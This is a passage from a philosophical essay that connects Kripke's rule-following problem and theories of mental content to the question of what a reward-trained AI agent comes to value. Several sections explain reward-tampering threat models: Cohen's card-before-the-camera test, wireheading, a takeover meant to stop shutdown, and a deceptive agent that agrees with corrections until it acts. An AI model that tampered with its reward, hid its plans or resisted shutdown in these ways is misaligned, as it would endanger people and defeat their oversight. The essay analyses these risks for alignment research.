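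The parallel with Kripke is close when it comes to mistakes. Smith's answer of 28 could come from someone who means plus but forgets to carry, or from someone who correctly calculates something else. The third row of the table is the simple dispositional theory, which counts whatever the agent does as correct. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that one account is true and ask whether an observer could find it, whereas Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact to find. Armstrong and Mindermann also restrict the observer to behaviour, while Kripke lets Jones cite any fact.

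That restriction matters for an artificial agent. Inspecting its internals would show whether it follows a fixed routine or compares the outcomes of different plans, which bears on the second row. The last row is harder to eliminate. The same circuit can be read as scoring Ana's comfort and keeping the high-scoring plans, or as scoring her discomfort on a reversed scale and keeping the low-scoring plans. This raises the same question as the case of Ana and the kettle, whether these are two hypotheses or two descriptions of one agent.

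People distinguish each other's preferences from their mistakes, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned all of these assumptions from observation. Designers who want to learn an agent's values by watching it would also need such assumptions, and the ones that work for people may not work for the agent.

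### When credit assignment fails

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes coming to fear Jessa after her twin, Tessa, punches him, and he calls this a credit-assignment failure. But his brain worked as it always does, changing the value of the concept that was active. The update is a failure only if a different one should have happened, and there are three obvious places to look for a standard that determines which.

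One possible standard for a correct generalisation is the reward code. The value function predicts reward, and its prediction of pain from Jessa is false, since Jessa does not hit people. But by the same standard, the generalisation that the designers in the smile example hoped for is also wrong. Their detector gives no reward for Ana's wellbeing when she is out of view, so an agent that still cares about her then predicts reward less accurately than one that values the sensor. Byrnes recognises this difficulty when he considers the thought "I will secretly hack into my own Steering Subsystem". An update that makes this thought more attractive improves the prediction, because the hack would produce reward, but he still calls it a bad update.

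Byrnes counts an update as good if it brings the value function closer to what the designer intended, and bad if it takes it further away. By this standard the hack is bad, but the standard doesn't explain why Byrnes's fear of Jessa still looks like a mistake, since nobody designed Byrnes. Kripke's question also applies to the designers. They have thought about a limited number of cases, so the sceptic can ask what makes it true that they meant people in general and not just people of the kinds they had in mind. Byrnes notes that the designer's intention may be vague or even incoherent, but mostly leaves the problem aside. Even a perfectly clear intention would establish only what the agent was supposed to value, and an agent that values the sensor instead need not be confused about anything.

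The remaining possibility is that the agent's own dispositions determine which generalisation is correct. If Byrnes learned that it was Tessa who hit him, he would presumably regard his fear of Jessa as misplaced and try to get over it. So perhaps an update is a failure if the agent would want to reverse it on learning the facts. This gives a plausible answer in the case of the twins and doesn't require a designer. But an agent may also be disposed to revise its values badly, for example when a persuasive liar talks to it, and it is again hard to explain in terms of dispositions why that is an error. An agent's attitudes can also conflict. Byrnes describes an agent that values obeying the law but does not value the fact that it does. It might deliberately manipulate its own credit assignment to stop valuing obedience to the law. The result would be a failure judged by the value it removed,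 but a success judged by its attitude towards having that value.

| Update | Reward code | Designer's intention | What the agent would revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes comes to fear Jessa | bad | does not apply | bad, if he would drop the fear on learning the truth |
| The agent comes to like hacking its reward | good | bad | depends on what else it values |
| The agent comes to care about Ana out of view | bad | good | depends on what else it values |

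AI researchers have argued over the word "misgeneralization" for much the same reason. They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent behaves well in training but then pursues something its makers did not want. Critics complain that "mis-" suggests there was a natural, correct generalisation that the agent missed. One of them proposed "malgeneralization", which implies only that the outcome was bad. Defenders reply that programmers say their software behaved incorrectly whenever it doesn't do what they intended, and that "misgeneralization" is no worse than this ordinary usage.

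That defence relies on the designer's intention. Under a more technical definition, an agent misgeneralises if it remains competent in a new environment but earns little of the reward it was trained to maximise. An agent can misgeneralise under one definition and not the other. If an agent rewarded for human happiness confines people to cells and keeps them on heroin, its reward may be high. It has then generalised well under the technical definition, and the fault lies in the reward its designers wrote. The technical definition also requires the reward function to apply in the new environment, which it may not. For example, the task "Predict the next word of this human text" has no right answer where no human has written a text.

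### Better dispositions, or facts that need no explanation

Kripke's critics have tried to repair the dispositional theory. Simon Blackburn answered the first objection by arguing that even a glass has infinitely many dispositions. For example, it would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, Jones would give the sum of two enormous numbers if she could keep applying her usual procedures for long enough.

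Paul Boghossian answers that the glass would still be the same sort of glass on Alpha Centauri, while Jones would need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from that that she has the potential to be world champion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* add that the complaint is that Jones has no dispositions in these cases, not that we don't know what they are.

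Boghossian's objection is weaker against software. A program that adds 20-digit numbers may well add longer ones after a memory upgrade, without any change to its code. But the upgraded machine will also have limits and faults, so someone has to decide which of its outputs show what the program does and which are breakdowns. Kripke argued that a machine's hardware does not determine which outputs are breakdowns.

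Jared Warren tries to deal with mistakes by considering only normal conditions, in which nothing such as drink or exhaustion disturbs Jones's thinking. On this view, she means plus if she then reliably gives the sum and her other answers shrink towards zero as a share of the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who reliably gives the sum might still mean something else and be reliably wrong. Ruling out every such case seems to require adding that, in normal conditions, Jones means plus.

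Designers could run into the same trouble if they proposed that variable 4071 stands for whatever switches it on in normal conditions, with good light and no photographs around. They would exclude photographs only because they already took the variable to be about Ana. Someone who took it to be about a certain appearance would not consider a photograph abnormal.

David Lewis thought the sceptic had overlooked a simpler reply, that quadding means doing something different once the numbers get large, and nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to do that. In a machine, engineers could look for the part that makes the switch. Lewis uses the idea of a natural property to explain why adding is more uniform than quadding, but Boghossian doubts that this idea applies to mathematical functions. Even if it does, the reply works only against rivals that contain a switch, and "sensor", "smiles", "Ana"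 and "people" do not.

Other philosophers hold that it is a basic fact that Jones means plus, one that nobody can restate in terms of behaviour, brain states or anything else. Kripke thought this view desperate because it leaves the state of meaning plus mysterious and does not explain how a state of a finite mind could exclude every quus-like interpretation. Boghossian replies that Kripke would have to show that something is wrong with such facts, and that he never does.

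If the defenders of basic facts about meaning are right, the agent may really value Ana, but their view gives designers no way to produce or recognise such an agent. Boghossian and Hattiangadi have both argued that meaning does not depend wholly on physical facts. If they are right, two agents with identical parameters and histories could value different things, which makes the designers' problem harder. Not everyone who believes in basic facts about meaning accepts this further claim.

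### Continuing correction

Kripke's own response, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to concede that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demanded and to ask instead when people are entitled to say that Jones means plus. They are if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and her errors look like ordinary slips rather than answers like 5 to 68 + 57. Saying what others mean in this way is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs to find a grocer who counts as she does.

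Kripke's solution would let people say that the agent values Ana as long as it keeps treating her as they expect and responds to correction when it does not. The reward history would be only the beginning of this process. The philosopher George Wilson reads the solution as allowing facts about meaning after all, but holds that what people mean "gets settled only over the course of time". On that reading, what the agent values would also remain partly open, and each new correction would settle a little more of it.

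Critics reply that the solution depends on facts about rule-following, which it denies exist. "Say that Jones means plus only if her answers agree with yours" is itself a rule. If no fact determines whether anyone is following a rule, no fact determines whether people are following this one. Boghossian, Hattiangadi and Alexander Miller have made versions of this objection.

Agreement is also a poor test for a deceptive agent, because such an agent has a motive to agree. Suppose the agent that plans to wire Ana's face into a smile accepts every correction until it acts. By the test of agreement, people are entitled to say that it values her wellbeing. But its internal state already contains the plan, and an engineer who could read that state would withdraw the description.

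Some philosophers have nevertheless based proposals for AI safety on Wittgenstein's picture. They argue that people understand one another's instructions because they share a psychology, social groups and a culture, which the words themselves don't contain. Programmers can't make up for this by adding exceptions, because there are always more to add. A machine told to store as many oranges as possible may squeeze them flat, and banning squeezing does not rule out other unintended methods. These philosophers propose showing machines how people who understand each other carry out an instruction in many different settings. Trainers would also mark the machine's own attempts as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, without explaining why.

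Demonstrations in varied settings would rule out many separable rivals. But a mark of "satisfactory" is a reward, so this part of the remedy has the same weakness as Byrnes's reward button.

The same philosophers accept that new situations remain a problem, and illustrate it with a chess player who has one minute to move. She knocks over some pieces and uses part of the minute to put them back. No rule specifies whether those seconds count against her, and there is no shared practice yet. People can argue about it and reach a ruling, which these philosophers think machines cannot do because machines process symbols mechanically. That describes hand-written programs better than current language models, which can argue either side of the case. Timing is a harder problem for an artificial agent, because an agent acting alone has to choose before anyone has given a ruling.

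## Sensor or world: where in the causal chain the value attaches

Designers need to know whether an agent wants Ana to be happy or wants a positive reading from the detector, because an agent that wants the reading may treat Ana as an obstacle. Both goals are met in every ordinary case that earns a reward, and neither is contrived in the way quus is, though designers can manage without knowing whether an agent means plus or quus.

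The reward in the smile example is the last event in a causal chain. Each event normally causes the next, but something else could cause the next one instead.

| Event | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| Ana feels happy | (the start of the chain) |
| She smiles | Politeness towards a visitor |
| Light from a smiling face reaches the lens | A photograph of her |
| The camera records a smiling face | A video signal fed into its cable |
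| The detector reports a smile | A patch of wallpaper that the software misreads |
| The Steering Subsystem issues a reward of 1 | A program that overwrites the number in memory |

An agent that valued the light at the lens would be satisfied with a photograph but would gain nothing by overwriting the number in memory. An agent that valued the reward would be satisfied with anything in the right-hand column. Credit assignment raises the value of whatever concepts are active, and a capable agent could have a concept for every row. What could make the value attach to one row and not the others?

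### The strawberry and the button

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines teaching an AGI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. One person chooses objects and places them on the pedestal. Another watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there, which labels the scene as a success. After training, the AGI will produce its own objects. It might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool her, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Either would earn the label without putting a real strawberry on the pedestal.

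The labels come at the end of a causal chain that runs from a strawberry farm to the strawberry, the pedestal, the second person's eyes, her judgement and her finger. The designers want to pick out a link in the middle. But "things that come from strawberry farms" and "things that make her think she sees a strawberry" also separate the successes from the failures.

Yudkowsky argues that the later links fit the labels *better* than the strawberry does. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Nothing about strawberries explains this label, but an AGI that understands the control room can attribute it to the peel. A concept from late in the chain accounts for everything that leads to a button press, including strawberries, while a concept from early in the chain can't account for later events such as the slip. So if the AGI knows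 enough about people and buttons, "whatever gets the button pressed" will always be the most accurate classifier of the labels.

The size of this advantage is easy to illustrate. Suppose Ana's detector misreads one face in 100, and that the agent has seen 1,000 faces, 10 of which the detector misread. A hypothesis on which reward tracks smiles, with a 1 per cent error rate, gives this record a probability of

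0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 2⁻⁸¹

An agent that understood the detector well enough to foresee each misreading would give the record a probability close to 1. A simplicity prior would have to favour smiles by more than 81 bits to make up the difference. A preference of 20 bits was enough in the comparison between smiles and smown faces because the evidence before t favoured neither. Here the ordinary training data counts against the concept the designers want.

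The AGI could also test whether the label depends on strawberries or on the button by pressing the button with an empty pedestal, but the result would support the button. Yudkowsky suggests that the AGI should instead ask its designers which concept they meant, because the experiment interferes with the channel they used to convey it. He also considers making the AGI conservative, so that it would buy the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket as in training.

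A third approach is to restrict the learner to simple, direct relations between the object and the label that don't involve the second person's psychology. The AGI might still learn some very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that contains an implicit model of what fools her. Yudkowsky doesn't think this problem is hopeless. For example, the learner could keep everything it infers about her in one part of its model, or stop adding complexity to the strawberry concept once it works well enough.

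A young AGI might understand strawberries long before it understands people, in which case it would form the concept that better fits the labels only after it had become capable. Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the AGI adopts as its goal whichever concept best predicts the labels, but an agent could know exactly what gets the button pressed and still want strawberries.

### The magic box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne give a more formal version of the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). To show that the problem does not depend on a bad measurement, they imagine a magic box that displays exactly how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and software converts it into a signal that the agent receives as its reward.

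Let b be the number on the box, c the number the camera sees and r the reward. The agent can form two hypotheses about every moment:

- reward tracks the box, so r = b
- reward tracks the camera, so r = c

The camera has always had a clear view of the box, so b and c have always been equal and both hypotheses fit the whole history. The agent can test them by holding a card with a different number between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the card shows 1, the agent receives 1, which refutes the first hypothesis. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain that the agent would then concentrate on the number its camera records. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a version with smiles, in which the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person onto its camera.

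In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people could.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so will pay a small price for useful information.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
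4. The test costs it little.
5. Some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward, if necessary by taking over the world.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to run the test, and the other two make the result catastrophic.

A simple calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions depend on one another. Suppose the box is stuck at 0.6, the test costs one step's reward, and the agent cares about its next T rewards. It gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p. If that hypothesis is right, the agent can gain 0.4 on every later step by leaving the card in place. The test is roughly worth running if

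p × 0.4 × T > 0.6

If p is one in a thousand, the agent should run the test if it cares about more than 1,500 steps. If p is one in a billion, it should do so only if it cares about more than 1.5 billion. An agent that cared only about the next five rewards should run the test only if p were above 0.3. Cohen therefore considers short-sighted agents one of the more promising ways to avoid the problem. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, so it avoids trying anything very new.

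Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get a reward when I win" is much simpler than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer gives me a reward when it records a win". But an agent that does useful work in the world already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

Designers could try to refute the camera hypothesis in training by covering the camera with a card themselves and pressing a button that means "this reward does not count". But the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward tracks the camera except when someone presses the button. Cohen thinks enough such measures might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and would like someone to test this.

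An agent is *wireheading* when it takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was supposed to reward. The name recalls experiments from the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever that sent a current into their brains, some for 24 hours without stopping to eat or drink. Cohen's agent would be more dangerous than a person on a drug binge because it would still plan well. It would keep looking for ways to protect its reward, such as a defence against comets, even if they only reduced the risk of an interruption from one in a million to one in ten million. These projects would use energy that people need to grow food.

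The card does not distinguish between the later links the agent might settle on, because the reward equals the number the camera sees, the number in the cable and the number in memory. Cohen's interviewers asked why the agent would not just change the number in memory, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut the agent down, so it would have to take over the world anyway.

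### What the card refutes

The card refutes a hypothesis about a number that arrives in the agent's computer. This gives the agent a reason to leave the card in place only if the agent already wants that number to be high. Cohen and colleagues assume that it does, and they write in their abstract that such an agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". They mean that a large reward may be a message that something else is good, or it may be the good thing itself, and no observation can refute the second reading.

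No observation can refute the first reading either, if the agent treats rewards as evidence. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) compares a reward to the signal the retina sends when someone looks at a distant object. The signal changes the person's estimate of the distance, but the estimate is not about the signal. Similarly, a mind might use rewards to estimate a hidden quantity, which de Font-Reaulx calls basic value, and aim to increase that quantity.

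If θ stands for the facts about what is valuable and o for the latest signal, the agent updates by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability of o given θ

If this agent holds a card showing 1 in front of its camera, it will receive a 1 whatever θ is. The probability on the right is then the same for every θ, so the agent's beliefs about θ do not change. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can disregard once they know how it works.

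This shows that a learner can be highly sensitive to rewards without any reason to wirehead. But the update requires a model of how signals depend on what is valuable, and the learner cannot get that model from the signals. If the box and the camera always agreed, the history fits both a model on which rewards are evidence about the box and one on which they are evidence about the camera. De Font-Reaulx also accepts that learning fails if the signals are systematically misleading, as when healthy eating is what matters but the reward comes from sugar. An agent in Ana's house could make the same mistake about polite smiles. Basic value also need not correspond to anything in the world. In De Font-Reaulx's example, Kurt's mind optimises for holiness even if nothing is holy.

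### Reward as a cause of values

The AI researcher Alex Turner rejects the assumption that a trained agent wants reward at all. Turner's slogan is that reward is not the optimization target. He imagines a person who presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts trash in a can, and argues as follows:

1. A reward strengthens the computations that led to it.
2. While the agent is clearing up trash, those computations are mostly about trash.
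3. So the rewards produce an agent that seeks out trash and puts it away.
4. When the agent later becomes clever enough to understand the button, it judges the plan of pressing it by the values it already has.
5. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less trash would end up in the can. So it leaves the button alone.

A common reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it will eventually select agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for leaving descendants and produced people who want many other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If the agent receives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

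Turner's argument is about methods that directly adjust an agent's tendency to act and do not plan with a world-model, although he expects similar results more widely. He agrees that AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected reward, would seize the button. The argument also depends on the agent not thinking about reward early in training. In 2025 he conceded that a language model has read about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins. Such a model might clear up trash while thinking that this will score well, and the reward would then strengthen that thought.

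Byrnes concludes, more moderately, that a drive to wirehead is possible but not inevitable in brain-like agents. An agent can want reward only if it has a concept of reward and its learning process has assigned credit to that concept. Most people have a weak drive to wirehead, since they like to feel good, but they also care about other things. Byrnes expects a weak drive to be hard to avoid in an AGI. He agrees with Cohen that a strong one would be dangerous, because the agent would foresee that people would stop it from wireheading.

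On Byrnes's account, the first concept that predicts the reward well tends to keep the credit, because an accurate prediction leaves no error to correct. Under the earlier update rule, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a prediction equal to the sum of the active concepts' values, the smile concept has a value of about 0.97 after five mornings. The agent then learns about the detector and thinks of both the smile and the detector on the sixth morning. The remaining error is 0.03, so the smile concept ends at 0.98 and the detector concept at 0.02. If the agent had understood the detector from the start, each concept would have ended at 0.5.

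This protection lasts only while the first concept keeps predicting well. Suppose the detector goes off by mistake in an empty room, while the agent is thinking about the detector and not about smiles. The prediction is 0.02 and the reward is 1, so the value of the detector concept rises to 0.51. On the next ordinary morning, the two concepts together predict too much reward and both lose value, with smiles falling to 0.74 and the detector to 0.26. One false alarm has moved about a quarter of the value to the detector, and further false alarms would move the rest. Yudkowsky's banana peel could therefore affect what the agent values even if the agent never chose its goal for predictive accuracy.

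### Where the two sides disagree

Cohen thinks that part of the dispute is about words. When Hear This Idea's interviewers asked him about Turner's argument, he replied that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent, one with an enormous bias towards one account of what it should maximise. He prefers his own wording because it draws attention to where such a bias would come from.

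Byrnes's account suggests that a bias towards smiles could come from the order in which an agent learns concepts. An agent that valued smiles before it had a concept of the detector would behave as if it had a strong bias towards smiles, although nobody gave it one at the outset. If learning order reliably has this effect, Cohen's third assumption may fail for many agents besides chess programs.

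The disagreement about planning is substantive. Cohen's agent uses its world-model to predict future reward and chooses the plan with the highest prediction. Byrnes's agent judges plans by the value its concepts have now, as Byrnes himself does when he feels neutral about the thought of cocaine. Cohen's agent would try the cocaine, at least if it expected no lasting damage to its future rewards.

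Cohen's best argument for his kind of agent concerns tasks where the goal is not known in advance. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of new video games, 50 times each. It would do badly if it relied on fixed habits from earlier games, so it has to work out what earns points within the first few plays of each new one. It must therefore treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what to pursue, and it can interfere with anything it observes. Cohen also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to earn it.

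This argument shows that a versatile agent needs to learn new goals from feedback, but not that the agent comes to ultimately want the feedback itself. A new employee looks for signs of what the manager likes and may still care mainly about the customers. But if training rewarded only the score, across thousands of unrelated games, the agent would have very little else to care about consistently. Turner himself allows that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because those thoughts would be useful in every task, while thoughts about mazes or sonnets would be useful in only a few.

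Cohen also replies to the comparison with evolution. Evolution could not prepare people for sperm banks before they existed, but a learning algorithm with a good world-model can simulate situations that have not yet occurred, check how the agent would behave in them and correct it. If training includes simulated cases in which the agent could tamper with its reward, and scores the agent's actions by the reward they would bring, it will teach the agent to tamper. Designers could leave these cases out, and would have to if they followed Turner's advice to keep the button out of reach early on.

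In an online discussion of Turner's essay, a commenter proposed an experiment to test the disagreement. An agent does a simple task in one corner of a grid. In a distant corner, an automatic system sets buttons whose pattern determines the reward. The pattern matches the agent's success at the task 99 per cent of the time and is random otherwise. The commenter predicted that a simple learner would do the task and never touch the buttons, provided that random presses usually brought a very bad reward. The commenter also predicted that many planning agents would learn to set the buttons, most likely those built for thorough exploration. Turner replied that these predictions sounded somewhat like his own. The two sides may therefore disagree more about which kind of algorithm an advanced agent will use than about how any particular algorithm would behave.

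### The frog and the fly

Cohen borrowed the words "distal" and "proximal", meaning far and near in the causal chain, from a problem in the philosophy of mind. The usual example is a frog that snaps at small dark specks moving past it. In a pond these are mostly flies, and a cell in the frog's visual system fires when one goes by. The firing might represent the fly, the light coming from it or the dark patch on the frog's retina. Choosing between them is the *distality problem*. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls it the horizontal problem, to separate it from the vertical problem of whether the cell represents the fly as a fly, as food or as a black dot. (The disjunction problem, of why the cell does not represent "a fly or a pellet", is different again.)

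A popular family of theories of mental content appeals to biological function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says these theories usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. But function alone doesn't solve the distality problem. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson discusses cells in a toad's midbrain that respond to worms. If the toad's visual system has the function of activating these cells in response to worms, it also has the function of activating them in response to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, since it does the first by doing the second.

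Ruth Millikan answers this by looking at what uses the signal. In Artiga's example, certain neurons in a dragonfly steer it towards its prey, which it catches about 95 per cent of the time. The steering system succeeds when the dragonfly gets something to eat. The mosquito explains that success better than the pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye does, because light is not food. Artiga accepts this as a solution to the horizontal problem.

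The solution's implications for a reward learner are much less clear. The detector's report can supply everything that training responds to, whereas the light can't feed the dragonfly. If success means getting reward, the report explains the agent's success more reliably than the smile does. If success means doing what the designers wanted, the smile or Ana's happiness explains it better. Natural selection connects the dragonfly's signal to food, but an artificial agent has no obvious equivalent unless its designers' purpose counts.

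Karen Neander proposed a rule based on information. A retinal pattern carries information about the worm but not the reverse, so the worm is the right content. In the smile example, the same rule might take the content past the light and the smile to Ana's mood, which the designers would welcome. But Peter Schulte objected that the rule can take the content too far back along the causal chain. Toads that need potassium might evolve to hunt an insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Neander's rule would then have the toads' cells represent potassium, although she held that perception represents surface features such as colour. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that more recent theories based on information also attribute content to the wrong link.

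Schulte's own solution uses *constancy mechanisms*, which keep a representation steady while the sensory input changes. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches, even though its image on the retina grows. The normal cause of seeing a ball of that size is therefore the ball, not any single retinal image. To rule out a long list of retinal images as the content, Schulte adds that the content must be the most natural, or least list-like, of the normal causes. If several natural causes remain, he chooses the nearest, which in the insect case is the colour. For the agent, this would favour Ana's smile over her mood. Garson objects that the preference for natural causes is ad hoc, and that constancy mechanisms are only one example of an older and more general idea from Fred Dretske.

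Nicholas Shea's answer fits a reward learner better, because he allows learning from feedback, as well as evolution, to give a system its functions. He looks for the condition that most directly explains how the system's internal states help it achieve the outcomes that learning or evolution has stabilised, which for the frog is the presence of a fly. In the agent's case, learning has stabilised whatever outcomes came before rewards, including both smiles and reports of smiles.

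### Several senses, one reward channel

Dretske conceded in 1986 that some creatures are too simple for the question to have an answer. A bacterium that finds north with a single internal magnet has only one route to what it detects, and nothing makes its state about north rather than about the pull on the magnet. The question can have an answer for a creature with two routes, such as Garson's example of a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Either the image or the sound can trigger the same internal state, so the state cannot be about either one and is instead about the snake, which causes both.

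Dretske argued against reading the state as about "this image or that sound", because the rat can learn new signs of a snake, such as a smell. The list of triggers therefore has no fixed end, and only the snake stays the same as the list grows.

Suppose the agent in Ana's house has a camera, a microphone and a pressure-sensitive hand, and any of them can switch on variable 4071. The agent also learns to recognise her footsteps. On Dretske's proposal, the variable stands for Ana, not for an image, a voice or a grip, so it is a mistake if the variable switches on for a photograph of her. This improves on a log of credit assignment, which fitted both readings.

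Now suppose the reward code uses the same three sensors and gives a reward of 1 whenever any of them detects a sign that Ana is happy.

| What happens | Ana is happy | Camera | Microphone | Hand | Reward code pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She smiles silently across the room | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| She hums with her back turned | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| She squeezes the agent's hand in the dark | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

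Dretske's reasoning eliminates the three middle columns, because no single sensor is involved in every reward. But the first and last columns remain, because every reward involves both Ana's happiness and the reward code's output, whichever sensor connects them. Neither is a list of sensory signs, and a preference for natural causes doesn't help us choose between them. A fourth sensor would add another middle column without changing the first or last.

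The agent's concept of the reward code could pass Dretske's test too. The agent might read a log, see a lamp light up or hear a click, and so learn that the code has issued a reward. Its concept would then stand for the code's output as clearly as variable 4071 stands for Ana. Dretske's proposal can explain what each concept is about, but not which one the rewards will make valuable to the agent.

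Designers might add a separate channel to report tampering. Arbital's *Environmental goals* discusses this for an agent that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. The agent's range of actions expands in stages, and each expansion gives it a new and easier way to get the reward without an apricot. During the early stages, a second signal marks such rewards as fake. The designers then switch that signal off and test whether the agent avoids new tricks that were never marked. The second signal cannot be the whole solution, because a capable agent will eventually be able to interfere with it too. The same would be true of a readout trained to report what the agent believes about the plate.

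Yudkowsky comments that an agent might learn only to avoid tampering with the reward button, without learning to care about apricots. If a stranger began interfering with the button, that agent might have no reason to keep producing apricots, while an agent that had learned to want them would continue.

Having several senses helps more if the agent uses them to form concepts before the rewards begin. An agent that already recognised Ana by sight, sound and touch, and had no concept of the reward code, could attach value only to its concept of Ana. On Dretske's account, that concept would be about Ana herself. Later false alarms could still move the value to the reward code, so Byrnes wants the value function to stop learning before it matches the reward perfectly. But the agent would then keep any mistakes it had already made, including any fear of the wrong twin.

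## Smiles, this person or all people: how general the valued concept is

Even if the agent in Ana's house has come to value something in the room rather than the detector's report of it, its designers still need to know how general that value is. An agent that cares only about Ana might rob a stranger to buy her a present, while one that cares about people in general might give Ana's medicine to five strangers who need it more. This question is separate from which link in the causal chain the agent values, because each link has a narrow version and a broad one.

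| What the agent values | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Positive readings from this detector | Positive readings from any detector of the same design |
| Smiles | Ana's smiles | Anyone's smiles |
| Wellbeing | Ana's wellbeing | Everyone's wellbeing |

All six combinations in the table fit the year of mornings. Even if designers could somehow guarantee that what the agent values falls in the last row, they would still not know which column it falls in.

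### One sample, many kinds

Kripke's causal theory of reference runs into the same difficulty with words. On this theory, someone points at an animal and says "that is a cat", the word then refers to the kind of thing the animal is, and other people learn the word from her. Nobody needs a correct description of cats, so people can be badly wrong about cats and still be talking about them. Kripke thought that if cats turned out to be demons, we should say that cats are not animals, rather than that there are no cats.

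An animal belongs to many kinds at once. An echidna, a spiny Australian mammal that lays eggs, is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so anyone who points at one points at a sample of all four kinds. The *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", is to explain what makes a new word introduced by pointing at the animal apply to it *as* an echidna and not as a mammal. *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (Reinikainen, 2024) quotes the classic statement of the problem by Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who use this example.

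Echidnas are easier to distinguish from mammals in general than Quine's rabbits are from rabbit stages, because a dog is a mammal but not an echidna. Devitt and Sterelny accept that people manage to name the kind they have in mind, and ask what makes the name refer to that kind.

In their solution, the speaker adds a description by thinking "that animal species", which rules out both mammals in general and the animal's left side. In a reward learner, the active thought could narrow the reference in the same way. If the agent was thinking about Ana and not about people in general when the reward arrived, the credit went to its concept of Ana.

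Reinikainen objects that the description must already refer to something. If "animal species" got its meaning with the help of a further description, then what that description refers to needs explaining too. Children also learn "dog" before they learn "animal". The agent has the same difficulty: the active thought can direct the credit to variable 4071, but something else has to make 4071 a concept of Ana rather than of women of her height.

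Reinikainen's own solution fixes reference without a description. It relies on what Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau call a *super-explanatory* property, one that explains many of a kind's other properties and why they occur together. Water's molecular structure, for example, explains its boiling point and its power as a solvent. A cat's genes and ancestry explain its whiskers, its hunting and arguably its cuteness, but being a mammal does not explain all of these. The visible features prompt someone to name the animal, and because being a cat explains those features, the word refers to cats. *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference* (2021) also defends purely causal naming and calls the qua problem an illusion.

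Reinikainen claims only that this works for some observable natural kinds, such as cats and gold. If we extended the idea to individuals, it might well favour Ana over people in general as what the agent values. Being human explains why she has a face that can smile, but her own history also explains why she smiles at tea and her particular way of smiling. A rule that selects whatever explains the most would then select Ana, which would be the wrong result for designers who wanted the agent to care about people in general.

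Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, expressed a similar hope in an online exchange with Yudkowsky about smiley faces. Legg expected a superintelligence to classify things by deep abstractions, and so to distinguish tiny smiley faces from smiling people. Yudkowsky agreed that deep abstractions matter, but argued that every example fits more than one. An apple is a red thing, a product of biological evolution and an economic resource. He added, as in his reply to Hibbard, that recognising an unusual smile, such as that of someone with severe facial burns, does not determine how to classify it.

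Legg's point does count against shallow concepts. "Red thing" supports very few predictions, and a learner that understood apples would rarely need it. But biological and commercial categories both support many predictions, and they group things differently. Biology groups a supermarket apple with a wild crab apple that nobody would buy, while trade groups it with a pear. "Ana", "someone who lives here" and "human being" are all useful concepts too, so a preference for depth would not determine which of them the agent values.

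### What a training period can fix

A different proposal is that a concept stands for whatever switches it on. Suppose that variable 4071 switches on for Ana and also, on dark evenings, for her sister. Then 4071 stands for "Ana, or her sister in poor light", and the agent is never mistaken about who is at the door. This is the *disjunction problem*, which philosophers associate mainly with Fodor. It resembles Kripke's objection that a simple theory of dispositions leaves no room for error.

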